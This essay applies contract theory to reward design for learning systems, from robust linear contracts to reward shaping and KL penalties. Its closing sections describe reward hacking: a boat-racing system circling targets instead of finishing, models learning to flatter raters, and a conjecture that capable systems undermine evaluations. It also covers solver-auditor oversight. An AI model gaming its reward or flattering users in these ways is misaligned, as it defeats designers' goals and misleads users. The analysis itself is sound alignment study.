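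Dumav, Khan and Rigotti (2021), in *Moral Hazard with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, study a principal and a risk-averse agent who disagree about how likely each result is and know that they disagree. The principal can pay the agent more for results he thinks are more likely than she does, and less for the others. Both expect to benefit from this side bet, so she would vary his pay even if she could observe his action.

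With two actions, the payment formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{u'(t_j)}=\lambda\,\frac{p^A_j}{p^P_j}+\mu\,\frac{p^A_j-q^A_j}{p^P_j},$$

where $p^A_j$ and $p^P_j$ are the probabilities that the agent and the principal assign to outcome $j$ if he works, and $q^A_j$ is the probability he assigns to it if he coasts. The first term is the side bet and the second is the incentive to work. Her beliefs about what happens if he coasts do not appear, because they do not affect the cheapest way to make him work.

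If the agent is more optimistic than the principal about the results of working, in the sense of MLRP, both terms rise with the result and so does his pay. If the principal is more optimistic, one term can rise with the result while the other falls. Pay can then fall as results improve, even if both agree that better results are stronger evidence of work.

For example, suppose the agent has log utility and could earn 100 in another job. Working lowers his utility by $0.3\ln 2\approx 0.21$. He thinks the low, middle and high results have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent if he coasts, and 20, 30 and 50 per cent if he works.

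| Principal's probabilities if he works | Pay for low | Pay for middle | Pay for high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 50% (same as the agent's) | 74 | 127 | 148 |
| 15%, 25%, 60% | 68 | 157 | 135 |

Changing each probability by ten percentage points or less is enough to make the middle result pay more than the high one. But by the principal's own estimates, the second schedule saves her only about 1.2 on average compared with the first, or less than one per cent of the payment. Much of the contract's shape therefore depends on small differences of opinion about the probabilities that have little effect on her profit.

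Dumav and colleagues also examine smaller changes in the principal's beliefs. In a case with three outcomes and constant absolute risk aversion, she slightly raises the probability she assigns to one outcome and lowers that of another by the same amount. Pay then falls for the first outcome and rises for the second. Pay for the third stays the same if she can observe the agent's action, but changes if she cannot, because the incentive constraint depends on all three payments.

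With only two outcomes, a small change in the principal's beliefs usually doesn't change the contract, because the participation and incentive constraints determine both payments and depend only on the agent's beliefs.

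## Choosing a simpler contract and pricing what it gives up

A principal who doubts her estimates can offer a commission or a bonus instead of the exactly optimal contract. To choose sensibly, she needs to know what the simpler contract protects her against and how much profit she gives up by using it. The best-developed case for commissions uses a worst-case guarantee, which is the least a contract can earn her in any situation consistent with what she knows.

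### Guarding against unknown actions

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows some of the actions available to the agent but suspects there are others. Both parties are risk-neutral, payments cannot be negative, and the worst possible result is worth zero.

Suppose the only action the principal knows about costs the agent 200 and brings in 1,800 on average, and she offers him a third of the result. That action would give him $600-200=400$. He may have a better action that she doesn't know about, but he won't accept less than 400 after costs, so his average pay must be at least 400. She keeps two dollars for every dollar she pays him, so she earns at least 800 on average.

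With a share $\alpha$, the same reasoning guarantees her

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\max_i\,(\alpha R_i-c_i),$$

where the maximum covers the actions she knows about. She cannot count on more than this. If the agent also has a free action that brings slightly more than 1,200 on average, he will take it and leave her with about 800.

For a single known action, the guarantee equals $R+c-\alpha R-c/\alpha$. It is highest at $\alpha=\sqrt{c/R}$, where it equals $(\sqrt R-\sqrt c)^2$. In the example, the best share is one-third. A share of one-quarter guarantees 750, and one-half guarantees 700.

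Carroll proved that no other contract has a better guarantee. Any contract can be plotted as a curve showing the payment for each result. Whatever the agent does, his average result and average pay give a point in the smallest convex region containing the curve. He will only choose points where his average pay is at least what his best known action is worth to him. One of those points leaves the principal with the least. Apart from some special cases, it lies on the edge of the region, so a straight line can pass through it without going below the curve.

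The principal can use that line as her contract. It pays at least as much as the old contract for every result, so the known actions are worth at least as much to the agent as before. Along the line, her payoff rises with his pay, so it cannot fall below its old worst case. If the line pays him something for a result of zero, she can deduct that amount from every payment without affecting his choice, which leaves a linear contract.

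Other contracts may do equally well. If the known action always produces 1,800, a bonus of 600 for any result of at least 1,800 also guarantees 800. Carroll shows that if every known costly action can produce every possible result, only linear contracts reach the best guarantee.

The proof depends on limited liability, since otherwise the principal could sell the project to the agent. It also requires the hidden actions to be varied enough, although one hidden action of any kind is sufficient. The model does not suit jobs where the agent might be able to steal the output, because then no contract would guarantee the principal anything.

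Bonuses and prizes can do very badly when the agent has an action the principal didn't account for. Carroll's textbook chapter describes an agent who can produce the top result as often as the intended action does, at a slightly lower cost, but otherwise produces nothing. In the six-outcome example, the principal can induce action 4 by paying a prize of 8.8 for a result of 5.2. Suppose the agent has another action that costs him 2.1 and produces 5.2 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time. He prefers it to action 4, which costs 2.2, and the principal loses 0.15 on average instead of earning 2.89.

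### Drawing the share at random

Carroll compared contracts that the principal fixes in advance. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, the principal can improve her guarantee by choosing between linear contracts at random.

In the example, suppose the principal offers the agent a quarter of the result with probability 0.4 and half of it with probability 0.6. The quarter share alone guarantees her 750 and the half share alone 700, but the lottery guarantees 840 on average. The most damaging hidden action at a quarter share is a free one that brings 1,000, but an agent with a half share would choose the known action instead. He would take a free action at a half share only if it brought at least 1,400, and the principal would then keep at least 1,050 whenever the lottery selected the quarter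 share.

The lottery helps only if the agent's hidden actions do not depend on the draw and the principal is willing to judge the lottery by its average result. It also weakens the argument that commissions are good because they are simple, since a salesperson may dislike a commission rate chosen at random.

### When only the averages are known

Dütting and colleagues considered a different case, in which the principal knows every action, its cost and its average result, but not how the results are distributed around that average. They proved that a linear contract again gives her the best worst-case payoff.

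Zuo gives a short proof for results between zero and some maximum. As far as the principal knows, every action might produce only those two extremes, in proportions that give the right average. Only her payments for the extremes would then matter, and a straight line through them would pay the agent the same on average for each action as the original contract does. The straight line earns the principal the same amount whatever the true distributions are, because its average payments depend only on the average results. The original contract earns her no more than this when only the extremes occur, so its worst case cannot be better. As before, she can drop any fixed payment. If the line slopes downwards, she would do at least as well by paying nothing.

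When the worst result is worth more than zero, the same argument supports paying the agent a share of only the excess over that result, as in the first two-outcome example.

In April 2026, Zuo extended the result to agents who divide their effort between several tasks. The principal sees one measure for each task and knows how each measure's average depends on effort. The best contract pays a separate rate on each measure, such as 30 cents per dollar of machine sales and 10 cents per dollar of service contracts.

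The two-extremes argument fails with several measures because there is no single pair of extreme results. Zuo instead calculates, for each combination of efforts, the highest average pay the original contract could give the agent under any distribution with the right averages. He then finds the efforts at which this pay exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A linear contract, possibly with a fixed payment added, induces the same efforts and never pays less than the original. For some possible distributions, the two contracts pay the same on average for those efforts, so the original can do no better in the worst case.

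Zuo also considers teams whose members do not know the distributions either and plan for the worst case. If any member's pay is not linear in the measures, the only equilibrium that holds up under every possible distribution is one in which nobody works.

### How much a linear contract can lose

A contract with a good worst case may still give the principal a poor payoff when her estimates are right. To find the best linear contract, she can plot the agent's utility from each action, $\alpha R_i-c_i$, against the share $\alpha$, which gives a straight line with slope $R_i$ for each action. The agent chooses the action whose line is highest, so as the share rises he moves to actions with higher costs and higher average results. The highest stretches of these lines form the upper envelope. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)R_i$, so she needs to consider only the lowest share that induces each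 action.

In the earlier three-action example, idleness produces nothing, moderate effort costs 1 and produces 4 on average, and high effort costs 2 and produces 6. Under a commission, the agent switches to moderate effort at a one-quarter share of output and to high effort at one-half. The principal keeps 3 on average at either share, compared with 3.5 under the optimal contract, so using a commission costs her about 14 per cent of her optimal profit.

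Dütting and colleagues proved that with $n$ actions, the optimal contract can earn the principal at most $n$ times as much as the best linear one. At the share where the agent switches from one action to the next, he is indifferent between them, so the principal receives the whole increase in welfare. That increase is at most her payoff at that share, and therefore at most her payoff from the best linear contract. The highest welfare is the sum of at most $n$ such increases, counting the first action's welfare as one, so it is at most $n$ times the best linear payoff, and no contract can earn her more than the highest welfare.

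The following case comes close to the limit. Each action produces its result with certainty.

| Action | Result | Cost | Welfare | Lowest share that induces it | Principal's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |

A principal who can set each payment separately pays 97.2 for a result of 100 and nothing otherwise, which leaves her with 2.8. Every linear contract leaves her with at most 1. If the results rise even faster, the ratio of her best payoff to her best linear payoff gets closer to 3.

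In this example, each new action multiplies the result by ten but adds only 0.9 to welfare, so a large loss requires an enormous spread of results. Dütting and colleagues bound the loss by sorting actions into bands within which average results differ by less than a factor of two. The loss factor is at most twice the number of bands, which grows only with the logarithm of the spread. A similar bound holds for the spread of costs. Linear contracts are therefore far from optimal only when there are many actions and both average results and costs vary enormously. Dütting and colleagues think few standard applications meet all three conditions.

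Limiting the number of outcomes gives no such protection. Suppose that in the case above the agent produces either 0 or 100, and the chance of 100 is 1 per cent under action 1, 10 per cent under action 2 and 100 per cent under action 3. The averages are the same, so the principal still earns 1 with linear contracts. If action 3 very occasionally produces 101 instead of 100, the principal can offer a prize for 101 huge enough to cover the agent's cost on average, and keep about 2.8. With enough actions, three outcomes are enough to make the loss factor arbitrarily large. All these cases satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), so assuming it does not improve the bounds.

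The problem remains even if the principal can use any monotone contract. Dütting and colleagues add an action that costs more than the intended one and creates almost no welfare, but always produces a result slightly better than any other. The optimal contract offers a large prize for a rare result just below this best one. A monotone contract would have to pay at least as much for the best result, which would make the nearly worthless action attractive. The principal has to spread her payments over common results instead, and with $n$ actions her profit can fall by a factor of nearly $n-1$. Debt contracts can do no better here, since they are monotone.

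### Comparing rules on the six-outcome example

The actual price of simplicity is often much lower than these limits. In the six-outcome example, the exact optimum earns 2.95.

The best monotone contract is the flat bonus of 2.2 for any result of 5 or more, which induces action 4 instead of action 3 and earns the principal 2.89. To induce action 3, a monotone contract would have to pay about 2.22 for a result of 4.9 and 2.76 for anything better, leaving her only 2.43. Requiring monotonicity costs her little here because action 4 is nearly as good for her as action 3, whereas in the bad case above the costlier action was almost worthless.

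Under a debt contract, the principal takes the first $D$ of the result. Action 3 always produces at least 4.9, so its expected payment is $4.9875-D$. The agent prefers it to action 1 if

$$4.9875-D-2\;\ge\;\tfrac14(4.9-D),$$

which gives $D\le 2.35$. The constraint against action 2 allows any $D$ up to 2.4, and action 4 is always worse for him than action 3. The best debt contract therefore earns her 2.35.

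A linear contract is worth even less. Each step from action 1 to action 2 to action 3 raises the average result by 1.4875 and the agent's cost by 1, so he stays with action 1 until his share reaches $1/1.4875$, or about 67.2 per cent, and then moves directly to action 3. At that share the principal would keep only 1.63, less than the 2.01 she earns with a share of zero. If she pays 67.2 per cent only on revenue above 1, she keeps 2.31.

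The next table shows what each of these contracts earns if the numbers are right, and the least it can earn under the two kinds of uncertainty above.

| Contract | All numbers right | Only costs and averages right | Unknown actions possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 2.95 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Bonus of 2.2 for 5 or more | 2.89 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Debt, principal takes the first 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
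| 67.2% of revenue above 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.33 |
| No payment | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

The figures for the exact optimum are low because a small hidden opportunity can change the agent's choice. If he has a hidden free action that produces a 5 once in a hundred tries and a 1 otherwise, it earns him 0.039 on average, compared with 0.036 for each of his four known actions. He therefore takes the hidden action, and the principal gets almost nothing above the minimum result of 1. The figure of 2.01 for no payment in the last column assumes the usual tie-breaking convention, because an unpaid agent is indifferent between all his free actions.

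### Whether the worst case is the right test

A different contract does best in each column of the table. A principal who trusts all her numbers should use the exact optimum, one who trusts only the costs and averages should share revenue above 1, and one who fears hidden actions should pay nothing. Her choice depends mainly on which of these principals she is, and the theorems don't determine that.

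The worst cases can also be too pessimistic. The most damaging hidden action in Carroll's basic model costs the agent nothing, and Carroll accepts that producing large amounts for free is unrealistic. He shows that a linear contract is still optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each average result and this cost is a convex function of the average. If the minimum cost also depends on other measures she can observe, the best contract is linear in those measures too.

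A principal also rarely knows only the averages, since a company with enough sales records to estimate average revenue can usually see how revenue varies. In the six-outcome example, the principal would give up 0.64 to protect herself against distributions that she might be able to rule out from her records.

Carroll suggests a less literal reading of his result. People who write contracts cannot describe their situation exactly, so they may settle for a rule that does reasonably well across a range of approximate models. On this view, a commission is attractive mainly because its guarantee requires little information, and the proof that no other contract guarantees more is a further point in its favour.

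### Average-case results for uncertain costs

In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023) defend commissions without relying on worst-case analysis. Their principal knows how much effort each action takes and what it produces, but not how costly a unit of effort is for the agent she faces. She knows how this cost is distributed across agents and wants to maximize her average profit.

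An agent who gets half the result chooses the same action as one who keeps all of it but finds effort twice as costly, because halving both the reward and the cost leaves his ranking of actions unchanged. If agents' costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, the half with the lowest costs will therefore act under a half share as the whole population would if each agent kept everything. The principal keeps half of what this half of the agents produces, so she earns at least a quarter of the greatest possible welfare, however many actions there are.

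The principal often does better than that. Suppose the work is worth 1 and agents' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she offers a half share, agents with costs below 0.5 accept, and she earns 0.25 on average. The greatest possible welfare is 0.5, but no contract can earn her more than 0.25. Alon and colleagues prove more generally that when costs are spread evenly from zero, a linear contract is optimal if the work would not be worth doing at twice the highest cost.

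If the lowest cost is above zero, Alon and colleagues also require that the lowest-cost agents not account for too much of the welfare. For example, suppose that higher costs are never more common than lower ones, and that agents with costs up to three times the lowest create at most a third of the welfare. A linear contract then earns at least a ninth of the total welfare. Alon and colleagues advise against taking such factors literally. The result matters because the loss no longer grows with the number of actions.

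A wide range of costs does not by itself limit the loss. If costs run from 1 to 100 but only agents with costs below 1.01 are worth employing, the principal in effect knows the cost of every agent who matters, so the loss can again grow with the number of actions.

Linear contracts can do worse when agents differ in their chances of success as well as their costs. Alon and colleagues cite a result by Castiglioni and others that, even with two actions, the loss from using a linear contract can grow in proportion to the number of agent types. The average-case argument is therefore strongest when agents differ mainly in how costly they find the work.

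The exact optimum also becomes harder to use when agents' costs are private. It may require a menu with about as many contracts as there are agent types, and it can earn the principal less when agents' costs are generally lower.

### Choosing a rule

A principal with rough estimates can start by calculating how much each simpler contract would cost her. She can find the best monotone contract by adding the constraint $t_{j+1}\ge t_j$ for each pair of neighbouring outcomes to the linear programs she has already solved. To find the best linear contract, she only has to check the shares at which the agent switches actions. If a simpler contract costs her one or two per cent, as the flat bonus does in the six-outcome example, errors in her estimates are likely to matter more than that loss.

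The remaining choice depends on the agent's opportunities and on which estimates she trusts:

- **The agent cannot alter results, and the probabilities are well measured.** A bonus for the results that best indicate the intended action is usually close to optimal. If the exact optimum earns much more, she can use it with a safety margin.
- **He can discard output.** She needs a monotone contract. The flat bonus still earns 2.89.
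- **He can also add his own money.** The flat bonus fails, but the debt contract still earns 2.35.
- **He can gamble with results at no cost.** Sharing revenue above the worst result is then slightly better than debt, at 2.31 against 2.28.
- **She trusts the averages but not the spread.** She should again share revenue above the worst result.
- **He may have actions she has never seen.** A share of $\sqrt{c/R}$, with $R$ measured above the worst result, gives the best guarantee if the known action is worth enough. If he already produces a good deal without pay, as in the six-outcome example, paying nothing may guarantee more.
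- **Agents differ mainly in their cost of effort.** A commission of around one-half is a reasonable starting point, provided that agents with fairly high costs are still worth employing.

Before choosing a commission, the principal should find the lowest share that induces the work she wants. If that share is close to one, as in the case with shares of 90 and 99 per cent, the agent will receive nearly all the revenue, and a bonus may leave the principal with much more than a commission would.

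The principal should set the share slightly above the switching point. In the six-outcome example, raising the share of revenue above 1 from 67.2 to 70 per cent costs her 0.11. The agent then prefers action 3 to action 2, his next-best choice, by about 0.04, so he will still choose action 3 if the action costs him up to about 2.04 instead of 2.

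## Whether the argument carries over to rewards for learning systems

Contract theory seems to favour simple, readable reward rules for learning systems, even if exact but complicated rules are slightly better on paper. A reward rule is in effect a payment schedule for behaviour that its designer only partly sees. Exactly optimal schedules can pay less for better results, and a small error in an estimate can make the agent switch to another action. A designer who computed such a schedule would also struggle to tell whether an odd feature was intended or a mistake.

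The advice may be good for training rewards too, but much of the reasoning behind it does not carry over. Optimal contracts are non-monotone and fragile largely because payments cost the principal money, whereas training rewards cost the designer nothing. Linear contracts are robust because they give the agent a fixed share of the principal's true payoff, but the designer of a training reward usually cannot measure the true payoff.

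### Rewards cost the designer nothing

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn high rewards. A reward is a number the training program uses to adjust the system, so the designer spends no more by awarding a million than by awarding one. She has no reason to look for the smallest rewards that work, and she can make them negative because they have no floor.

The odd schedule in the six-outcome example came from searching for the cheapest payments. If paying the agent cost the principal nothing, the principal could set the agent's pay equal to the result. The agent would then choose action 3, which has the highest welfare by 0.1, and his pay would rise with the result.

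The exact optimum would also make a useless training reward. It leaves the agent with 2/55 whichever of the four actions he takes, so a learner comparing them would find no difference. The contract model assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, but nothing in training makes a learner do so.

If the designer could observe the true value of each result, she could reward it directly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare giving a robot the true human utility function to selling the firm to the agent. The commission rate does not matter for a learner with no costs of its own, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour scores best. The designer's problem is choosing what to measure, which the theory of linear contracts mostly takes as given.

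For this reason, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the designer's values from the training rewards in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treating rewards purely as tools for steering behaviour. They say training "incentivizes" a behaviour only if it makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the system reasons about rewards.

This gradual adjustment is another difference from contract theory, where the agent already knows all his actions and picks the best. A learner has to try a behaviour before training can reinforce it. Suppose the strongest evidence of good work is a result that good work produces once in a thousand attempts. A large enough prize for that result would motivate a risk-neutral agent, but a learner that did good work 500 times would have a 61 per cent chance of never receiving the prize.

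### Penalties bring some of the costs back

Designers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If the base model gives response $y$ with probability $\rho_0(y)$, the reward is $r(y)$ and the strength of the penalty is $\beta$, the best the trained model can do is

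$$\rho(y)\;\propto\;\rho_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding true value is then no longer ideal. In its example, the base model gives a slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$ and rewards equal to those values, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23 per cent, and the average value is 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69 per cent and the average value to 1.69.

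With only two responses, this is equivalent to making the same reward larger. The shape of the reward matters once there are more responses and the designer caps the reward, which Wang and colleagues do to limit how far training can move the model. Raising the reward for one response lowers the probability of all the others by the same proportion. The average value therefore rises if that response is worth more than the current average and falls if it is worth less. The best capped reward gives the maximum to every response worth more than the trained model's average and zero to every response worth less.

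| Response | Base probability | True value | Best reward with a cap of 1 | Best reward with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average value after training | | | 0.81 | 1.48 |

With a cap of 3, rewards proportional to true value (0, 1.5 and 3) would achieve only 1.36. So scarcity can make the best reward differ from the designer's values in training too, but the best reward here never falls as the response improves.

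The formula also shows that the trained model's response probabilities change smoothly with the reward, whereas the agent in a contract jumps from one action to another at a point of indifference. If the reward for a response is too high by 1, the odds of that response rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by a factor of 55 when $\beta=0.25$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. When the penalty is very weak, the model can therefore be almost as sensitive to small errors as the agent in the theory.

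A penalty on length or computing time resembles the agent's cost of effort more closely. Suppose a longer answer raises the chance of being correct from 60 to 70 per cent, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The longer answer scores better on average only if the penalty for the extra text is below 0.1. The designer knows the penalty exactly because she sets it, but she has to estimate the gain in accuracy.

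Noise in the grading reduces the gain from extra accuracy. If the grader passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, the gain is only $0.1\times(0.9-0.2)=0.07$, so a penalty of 0.09 that was harmless without noise now makes short answers score better. An employer would have to pay a larger bonus to correct this, but the designer can raise the reward for a pass to 1.5 without spending money, which increases the gain to 0.105, more than the penalty.

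### Odd rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Because learners must find good behaviour by trial and error, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. A careless bonus can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016) illustrates this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a bicycle that must pass through four positions to reach a goal. Each step forward or back has a penalty of 1, and the step into the goal earns 100.

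Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward between positions. The bicycle now earns 2 by going forward and loses 1 by going back, so it gains 1 on each round trip. It can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. The same thing happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle rode in circles because the designers had rewarded it for approaching the goal without penalising it for moving away.

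Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, she adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. In the bicycle problem there is no discounting, so $\gamma=1$. The bonuses along any route to the goal then cancel except for the first and last potentials, and their sum is $\Phi(\text{goal})-\Phi(\text{start})$. Every route from the same start gains the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

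The potentials can be quite arbitrary. In the table, the goal has a potential of 9, and the last two columns give the potentials of the four positions.

| Move | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for going forward | Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 | Potentials 0, 7, −2, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| 3 to 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 to the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
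| Direct ride, total | 97 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 to 2 and back, total | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The rule in the last column has the same best behaviour as the original reward, although it looks like a mistake because it subtracts 10 when the bicycle moves towards the goal. Of the three bonuses, only the simplest, a flat 3 for going forward, does harm. A reader therefore has to judge a reward by its total over a whole course of behaviour, not by whether each number looks sensible.

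Contracts have a weaker version of this freedom, since adding the same amount to every payment leaves the agent's choice unchanged. But the principal would have to pay that amount, whereas adding a potential costs no money.

Ng and colleagues also show that any other added reward can change the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the invariance result to Porteus in 1975 and point out that the converse depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics. The theorem doesn't help if the original reward is wrong, because shaping then preserves the wrong behaviour. It also leaves open how quickly a learner improves. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best behaviour, which would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for training.

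Many different rewards lead to the same best behaviour, so a designer can train with a complicated one and inspect a simpler equivalent. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) simplifies shaped rewards into equivalent versions with few non-zero values. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the reward readable from the start by limiting its structure. Among the rewards that meet those limits and lead to the intended behaviour, it looks for the one that teaches the current learner most. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise balances how much a reward teaches against how few non-zero values it has.

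### Rewards for learners with limits

A designer may also want a reward that changes the best behaviour, if the learner would never have reached that behaviour anyway. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define an optimal reward by what the learner achieves with it. Let $h_r$ be the history that results when a particular learner trains on reward $r$, and let $F(h_r)$ be the designer's own score for that history. The optimal reward is

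$$r^*=\arg\max_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big],$$

averaged over the environments the learner might face.

They illustrate this with a simulated animal that scores a point for every moment it is not hungry. It cannot eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners of a grid. An exhaustive search through 3,240 rewards found that the best one gives −0.05 when the animal is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1 when it is fed but thirsty, and 0.5 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty. This differs from the obvious reward, which gives 1 whenever the animal is fed and 0 otherwise.

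The rewards for the two fed states hardly matter because the animal is so rarely fed, so the higher reward for being thirsty is less perverse than it looks. The gap of 0.04 between the rewards for the two hungry states matters more, because it teaches the animal to drink even though drinking scores nothing. Only a narrow range of gaps around 0.04 did better than ignoring thirst. When the reward made relieving thirst too attractive, the animal spent its time drinking and ate less. Like an optimal contract, this optimal reward is odd and sensitive to error, but for a different reason, which is that it compensates for the way this animal learns.

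*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) examines the learner's limits directly. A simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, all moves look equally good and the bird wanders at random. An extra reward for moves it has not made recently leads it to search systematically. Once the bird can plan eight steps ahead, which is enough to find the worm from anywhere, no other reward works better than one that only counts worms.

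In a second version, the bird can plan ahead without limit but cannot see the worm until the bird reaches it. The best reward found puts nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating. Sorg and colleagues conclude that limited agents should often have goals that differ from their designer's, and that the right difference depends on the agent's limits. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the benefit of giving an agent different goals weak mitigation of limited computational resources.

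Insisting on a simple reward can lead to worse results when the learner is limited. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage of a different reward disappears for a learner without limits. A designer who tuned a reward to one system's weaknesses should therefore expect to revise it for a more capable system.

### A simple proxy does not inherit the guarantee

Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts covers even actions the principal never thought of. It depends on the agent being able to earn more only by earning more for her, so it does not extend to every simple reward. In the earlier example, the agent received a third of the result and would not take an action that paid him less than 400 on average, so the contract guaranteed the principal at least 800 on average.

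Suppose instead that she pays a third of recorded sales, and that he can record sales that never happened. He still needs an average payment of at least 400, which guarantees recorded sales of 1,200. Real sales could be zero, and she would then lose 400. The rule is as simple and monotone as before, but it now guarantees only recorded sales. If she knew that the record overstated real sales by at most 100 on average, she would still keep at least 700 on average after paying him.

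The repair that Bacchiocchi and colleagues propose also requires an accurate measure of the principal's reward, because it gives the agent a share of that reward. If the measure were faulty, the agent could gain from its errors.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling targets without finishing the race. A reward of one unit per point is about as simple and readable as a reward can be. That simplicity didn't prevent the problem, though it may have made it easier to diagnose.

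### Incomplete contracts and unwritten terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare misspecified rewards to what lawyers call incomplete contracts, which do not specify what should happen in every situation. People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, or because a court could not verify the relevant facts. Reward designers likewise overlook situations, run out of time, or want things they do not know how to express as a reward. The two conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

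They compare a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room with a person paid for the same job. A vase stands in the way. Neither the robot's reward nor the person's contract mentions vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. The person walks round it because she expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

Simple pay schemes for people thus rely on laws and norms to fill in the missing terms. A commission contract can be simple because those laws and norms also discourage the salesperson from fraud. A simple training reward has no such support unless the system has learned the norms in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must draw on norms from outside the reward. The robot in their example has only its reward to guide it, while a language model has at least been trained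 on a great deal of text about how people treat other people's property.

They also draw on Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model of an agent with several tasks. If only some tasks are measurable, strong rewards for those pull effort away from the rest, so a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. Similarly, a designer might reward a self-driving car less for speed so that it does not neglect cooperation with other drivers. For a learner, this works only if something else also guides its behaviour, such as a penalty for diverging from the base model, because halving the reward for speed does not change which behaviour scores best when speed is all that counts.

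### Reward hacking as a hidden-action problem

Reward hacking means scoring highly without doing what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as the inevitable result of optimising a compressed version of the real goal. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar conclusion from the 1991 multitask model.

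In their model, the system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output. The designer gives quality $i$ weight $w_i$, but her evaluation covers only some of the qualities, with weights $r_i$. The system acts as if covered qualities had weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ and the others only $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $\lambda$ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives its behaviour.

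Suppose accuracy and clarity are equally important, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only accuracy and gives it the right weight. Total value is highest when effort is split equally. If $\lambda=0.5$, clarity gets 20 per cent of the effort and total value is about 5 per cent below its maximum. If $\lambda=0.9$, clarity gets 1 per cent and the loss is about 23 per cent.

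Wang and Huang prove that when a system puts some effort into every quality, it always puts too little into those the evaluation leaves out. Unlike most employers, a designer can often calculate the weights $r_i$ from the reward model. Wang and Huang propose dividing the system's weight on each quality by the designer's. A ratio above one suggests that the quality gets too much effort. For example, when raters reward pleasing answers more than they are worth, the system learns to flatter. The ratio shows which qualities get more effort only when those qualities matter equally, since a vital quality with a low ratio can still get the most.

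They also argue that the problem grows as systems use more tools, because every pair of tools can interact. If every pair matters, there are 55 things to check with ten tools and 5,050 with a hundred. Five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with ten tools and 10 per cent with a hundred. These percentages measure coverage, not the loss, which depends on how much the unchecked interactions matter.

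Wang and Huang go too far when they treat a single overall score as the worst case because it has only one dimension. In their model, the designer's true goal is itself a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities, so a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. The number of dimensions matters less than whether the score gives each quality the right weight, which again depends on whether the designer can observe true value. They also suggest that sufficiently capable systems will start to undermine the evaluation itself, but this is a conjecture.

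Agarwal and colleagues apply the economics of law enforcement instead. A solver produces answers and an auditor decides which ones to check, and both are learning systems. The solver gets some benefit $\Omega$ from a persuasive wrong answer, and loses $d$ in reward if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns $g$ for catching a bad answer, pays $k$ for each audit and loses $f$ for a false alarm. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour when

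$$P(\text{good answer})=\frac{g-k}{g+f},\qquad P(\text{audit})=\frac{\Omega}{d}.$$

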